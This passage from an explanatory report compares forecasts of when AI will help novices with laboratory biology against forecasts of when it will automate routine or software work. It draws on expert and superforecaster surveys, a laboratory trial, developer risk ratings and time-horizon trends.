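Here d is the gap between the central dates (two years), s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations (three years each), and ρ is the correlation between the dates. The square root is the standard deviation of the gap between the actual dates. Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. A correlation of 0 means that knowing when A arrived would not help her predict when B will arrive. A correlation close to 1 means that if A is late, B will almost certainly be late by a similar amount.

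| Correlation between the dates | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that A comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 years | 68% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 years | 75% |
| 0.8 | 1.9 years | 85% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 years | 98% |

If the two dates are independent, she should be only 68% sure of the order, even though her central dates are two years apart. A correlation of 0.8 raises that to 85%. In both cases, the chance that A arrives within a year of 2028 is only about 26%, so she can be much surer of the order than of either date.

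A shared cause produces this kind of correlation. If both abilities depend on computing power, a shortage of chips might delay both by four years, moving A to 2032 and B to 2034. The forecast would still have the order right, even though both dates were badly wrong. Similarly, someone can be confident that a child will learn to walk before she can ride a bicycle without knowing when she will do either.

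Progress on two tasks that models do alone on a computer probably has many causes in common. For example, answering biology questions and processing invoices both improve when developers release a better model. But novices' success in the laboratory also depends on manual skill, and firms' use of AI also depends on old software and auditors. The dates when novices succeed and when firms adopt AI should therefore be less closely correlated, so a forecaster should be less sure which comes first.

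The formula also assumes that both events will eventually happen. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that novices will never reach some standard has to include that possibility separately, because in that case automation would come first if it arrives at all.

### Amodei's warning to the Senate

The best-known dated prediction about AI and biology came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In July 2023, he told a Senate subcommittee that the models of the time could fill in some difficult steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably" (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei, 2023). He said a straightforward extrapolation over two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to fill in all the missing pieces unless developers and governments put suitable safeguards in place.

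Amodei based his extrapolation on a rough measure of an AI system's power, which he got by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the training methods. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together these give growth of about sixfold to twentyfold a year. The low rate gives 32-fold growth over two years, and the high rate gives 8,000-fold growth over three. Growth that large makes big improvements likely, but it doesn't establish that a model will be able to do any particular biological task. For that, Amodei relied on six months of research with biosecurity experts, which he described only in general terms.

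The window forecast by Anthropic's chief executive ran from July 2025 to July 2026, and developers' ratings mostly fit his prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI made their first precautionary biology ratings in May and July 2025, and by July 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. But Anthropic's ratings aren't an independent check on the forecast, because he runs the company.

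Studies with people support the prediction less. Beginners in the Active Site trial were no more likely to finish the core work when they used models from the start of the window. PhD biologists who used Claude Mythos Preview still didn't write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. If "all the missing pieces" includes everything a novice would need, the published evidence doesn't show that AI had supplied them by July 2026.

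Peppin and colleagues quote a US national commission that concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon. This doesn't refute Amodei, who had testified only six months earlier and had also thought that the models of the time could give only partial help. The absence of an attack doesn't refute him either, especially since developers did add safeguards.

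Amodei seems to have been roughly right about how much biology models would know and how seriously developers would take it, but his claim about the whole process remains unconfirmed. His forecast can't be scored more strictly because one reader might take "a substantial risk" to mean 20% and another 70%. He also gave no date for the automation of ordinary work, and said that AI's effects on employment didn't fit neatly into the short, medium or long term. His testimony was therefore a forecast about biology, not about which would come first.

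### Too slow on tests

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) provide a better forecast for scoring in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters when AI would reach various levels of ability. One level was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of practical laboratory questions on which o3 had beaten most individual experts.

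Most of the forecasters thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030, but SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute then found that o3 had done so by April 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, models had probably reached another of the study's levels, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Most experts had expected the abilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

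Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But someone can know virology well without knowing how fast AI is improving, and the generalists did no better on this question. The forecasters also had to guess how well a top team would do, because Williams and colleagues measured the human teams' scores only after collecting the forecasts. That may explain part of the error, but probably not more than five years of it.

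People who followed AI closely made more accurate forecasts on other tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media, for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the top score on very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They underestimated progress in cybersecurity competitions (62% forecast, 82% actual) and somewhat overestimated it in fixing software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

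OSWorld, the desktop computer test, is the closest of these to routine office work. The best score was 24.5% when people made their forecasts. They expected it to rise to 60%, and Epoch AI reports a final score of 72.6%. So they expected very fast progress but still slightly underestimated how well models would handle ordinary computer tasks.

The same forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from Medium to High during 2025, which it did. Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters underestimated how much models could help novices. That may be right, but OpenAI gave the first High rating without definitive evidence of such help, so some forecasters may instead have underestimated how cautious OpenAI would be.

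The survey also covered two other OpenAI ratings, with median forecasts of 60% for a rise in cybersecurity and 65% for a rise in model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act without people. Both ratings rose. A Brier score measures such forecasts by averaging the squares of the gaps between each probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1:

((1 − 0.60)² + (1 − 0.30)² + (1 − 0.65)²) / 3 = 0.26

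A perfect score is zero, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, which is about what the group scored on the ratings. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the group didn't predict developers' decisions about danger as well as it had predicted test scores.

### Too fast in the laboratory

Forecasts of the Active Site trial missed in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before seeing any results, each person predicted what share of beginners in each trial group would complete all three core tasks.

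| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecast of the success rate for beginners using AI models was about five times too high. Superforecasters came closest to the actual rates, and virologists were furthest away. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups of forecasters were small. When they repeatedly resampled the answers, the three groups ranked in the same order more than 75% of the time, so the superforecasters' lead is probably real but could be due to chance.

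The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate beginners in general. They thought 30% would finish without AI, perhaps because people who have done a job for years forget how hard it was to learn. But they forecast the smallest relative effect from AI. They seem to have expected models to raise the success rate by about a third, while superforecasters expected them to double it, though these ratios are rough because they come from dividing one median by another.

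Superforecasters were nearly right about the internet group. They predicted an 8% success rate, or about six of 76 people, and five succeeded. They were much further off about the group with models, for which they predicted 16%, but four of 77 people succeeded. If the true rate had been 16%, a group that size would have had four or fewer successes less than 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for why the models, or the people using them, did worse than forecast.

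One trial doesn't establish that generalists forecast biology better than biologists do, and superforecasters, like everyone else, made the opposite kind of mistake about the virology test. Their advantage in this trial may have come from starting with how often people fail at long projects, which would help them forecast laboratory work but not fast-improving test scores.

### Why the errors went in opposite directions

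The virology test measures what a model can answer by itself, so scores can rise as soon as a developer releases a better model. Success in the laboratory also depends on the beginner, who has to ask good questions, spot wrong answers and handle living cells. A forecaster who treats both as measures of "AI's biology ability" could easily predict gains on the test too late and success in the laboratory too early.

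The second error may also have been a reaction to the first. The forecasts about the laboratory trial came later in 2025, after o3's virology test results were public. Someone who had just learned that models could beat virologists on practical questions might well have expected them to be good at teaching laboratory work. The two surveys had different participants, so this is only a possible explanation.

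Revenue forecasts went wrong in the same direction as the virology forecasts. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Their starting figure was outdated, but Epoch AI estimates that a correct one would have raised their forecast to only about $19 billion. Customers' spending on AI therefore grew faster than expected, although revenue doesn't measure how much of the work AI did without a person.

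Errors in opposite directions matter more when forecasting which ability comes first than when forecasting a single date. In the invented example, suppose A is a laboratory ability and B is a desk ability. If A arrives two years later than forecast and B two years earlier, the central dates become 2030 for A and 2028 for B. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance that A comes first falls from 85% to 15%. If both had arrived two years early, the order would not have changed.

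A forecaster could correct for this by moving forecast dates later for laboratory work and earlier for desk work, but the evidence for the pattern is only one laboratory trial and a handful of tests. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so a correction based on last year's errors could adjust for them twice.

### What would a result mean for the risk?

Experts in both biology studies also estimated how likely a disaster would be. In the earlier study, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3% in 2028. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team on the virology test. The median estimate was 1.25% for a future in which AI enabled half of non-experts to do the laboratory work for a known virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that make DNA to check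 customers and orders.

The median risk estimate rose slightly more for a high test score than for half of non-experts being able to do the work. This is strange, because the second would be much more direct evidence of danger. The difference may mean little when individual answers vary so much, but it is a reason to doubt that people had a settled view of what a high test score would imply.

Superforecasters seem to have put less weight than the experts on the test and more on practical ability. According to *AI and biological risk*, their median estimate rose from 0.38% to only 0.7% if AI matched the virologists on the test, but to 3% if AI gave non-experts practical help with laboratory work, planning and supplies together. The experts' estimate for that combination was 2.3%.

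Conditional estimates have to fit together. If p is the chance that AI matches the virologists, the overall risk should be

overall risk = p × (risk if it does) + (1 − p) × (risk if it doesn't)

With an overall risk of 0.3% and a conditional risk of 1.5%, p can't be higher than 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. This fits people who expected the event after 2030. (Group medians needn't fit together exactly, since the middle answer to each question may come from a different person.)

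When o3 met the condition, the estimate for 2028 should have moved towards 1.5%, but the median in the later survey, which began after o3's result, was still 0.3%. The participants were different, so the comparison is loose. Some may not have known about o3, and others may have expected safeguards to help. It also seems likely that people find a test result more alarming when they imagine it than when it arrives and little else changes.

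The laboratory trial changed forecasters' estimates only modestly. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which is small compared with the disagreement between individuals. Before the trial, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

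Parry and colleagues also asked people to estimate the risk if a future trial found that 25% of beginners finished with models and 5% without them. The median estimate was 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the estimated risk. This is reasonable because an attacker would still need a motive, materials and a way to avoid discovery, and because the question included accidents, which don't depend on novices.

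### Current forecasts

After learning the trial's results, the forecasters also predicted the results of repeating it with newer models. Their median forecast was that 7% of beginners with models would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The 2026 forecast is only slightly above the first trial's 5.2% and far below the 27% they had originally expected.

The forecasters agreed closely on the 2026 figure, with the middle half of the forecasts between 6% and 7.5%, but the actual result could easily fall outside that range. Even if the true success rate were 7%, chance could easily give a group of 77 anything from two to ten successes, or roughly 3% to 13%. The forecasters may also have adjusted too far to a single result. If bad advice held the beginners back as much as Rodriguez and colleagues suggest, newer models could raise the success rate faster than they forecast.

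Forecasts of automation give dates instead of success rates. In a survey from April to May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

The panel also predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. Experts said 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but in May, before it closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to the year-end forecasts.

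Reaching eight hours from there takes about 1.4 more doublings. At four to four and a half months per doubling, that is about half a year, which would put the date in late 2026 instead of 2028 or 2030. The panel may have had good reasons to expect slower progress, and a single model's result can be partly luck. But most of the panel answered before seeing that result, and the dates look late compared with the recent trend.

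The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts a harder milestone, the *automated coder*. It defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

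Kokotajlo's change came partly from faster measured progress and partly from a new view of what the job requires. He shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also decided that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year of human work instead of three. Starting from the 70 minutes of Claude Opus 4.6, and counting a working year as 2,000 hours, a model needs nearly 11 doublings to reach one year:

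- at 5.5 months each, about 59 months
- at four months each, about 43 months

The faster pace brings the date forward by about 16 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about another six months. Even with both changes, a steady pace from February 2026 gives autumn 2029, over a year later than his median. His forecast must therefore also rely on progress speeding up or on something else that a straight extrapolation leaves out.

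The two forecasters' dates for the same event differ by two years, which is as large as the gap between two different events in the invented example. An AI Futures Project comparison attributes much of this disagreement to different views of how reliable an automated coder has to be and how long its tasks are. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported that the group's dates had become slightly earlier.

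AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. In its earlier survey of 2,778 researchers, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the combined forecasts gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new work, and download and further train a language model. Building the website is the closest of these to ordinary business work, but it is still a one-off programming project.

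AI Impacts ran the newest survey round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave 2098 when asked when every occupation could be automated.

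Those two answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it should be possible to automate every occupation soon afterwards. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is 56 years, though the questions' different wording may explain part of it. Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and people at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

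| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats of the laboratory trial | Share of beginners with models who finish three core tasks | 7% in 2026, 11% in 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more | 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts), 2037 (public) |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
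| AI Impacts, earlier survey | Several separate tasks, such as building a payment site | At least 50% likely by 2028 |
| AI Impacts, newest survey | Every task, or every occupation | 2042, or 2098 |

### Where the definitions don't match

The forecasts for beginners give a success rate for a set year, while the others give the year when a set standard will be met. Comparing them requires an assumption about how the beginners' success rate will grow. If it rises by one percentage point a year, as it does in the forecasts between 2026 (7%) and 2030 (11%), half of them will finish in about 2069. If the odds of success keep growing by the same percentage each year, the date is about 2047. The forecasters gave neither date, and the 22-year difference, which comes from the choice of curve, is too large to establish which comes first.

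A 50% success rate may not be the right standard for beginners either, since misuse could become dangerous at a much lower rate than a firm would accept. By these forecasts, about one beginner in nine would finish the laboratory tasks with a model in 2030, and there is about an even chance that a model could by then complete long software tasks 80% of the time. Applying the same standard to both would put the software tasks first by a wide margin, but comparing when each becomes important could reverse the order.

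None of the automation forecasts is about routine work. Long programming tasks are skilled work, and a model could automate a clerk's job without becoming good at them. The automated coder forecast depends on a choice made by one unusual kind of company. AI would replace people in every task or occupation much later than in routine work, because that standard includes surgery, scientific research and plumbing as well as processing expense claims. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about artificial general intelligence leaves out mainly physical jobs, but it requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every other occupation. The median expert expected that in 2050, assuming it happens this century.

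Wording can also change the answer to a single question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to how the institute presented answers about slow and rapid AI progress as probabilities. It also notes that question wording changed people's estimates in one of the institute's earlier surveys. The 56-year gap in the AI Impacts survey is far larger than the two-year gap in the invented example, so a difference in dates between two surveys may be due entirely to differences in their questions.

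Researchers could avoid most of this by asking about the order directly. For instance, they could ask whether a randomised trial will show at least a quarter of beginners with AI finishing Active Site's three core tasks before an independent audit shows AI handling 99% of an ordinary firm's invoices correctly without a clerk. Each forecaster would then have to consider any causes that affect both, and nobody would have to combine dates from different surveys. But the answer would depend partly on who pays for the trial and the audit, because neither ability would count until somebody measured it. Researchers would therefore need to commit to running both tests on a fixed schedule.
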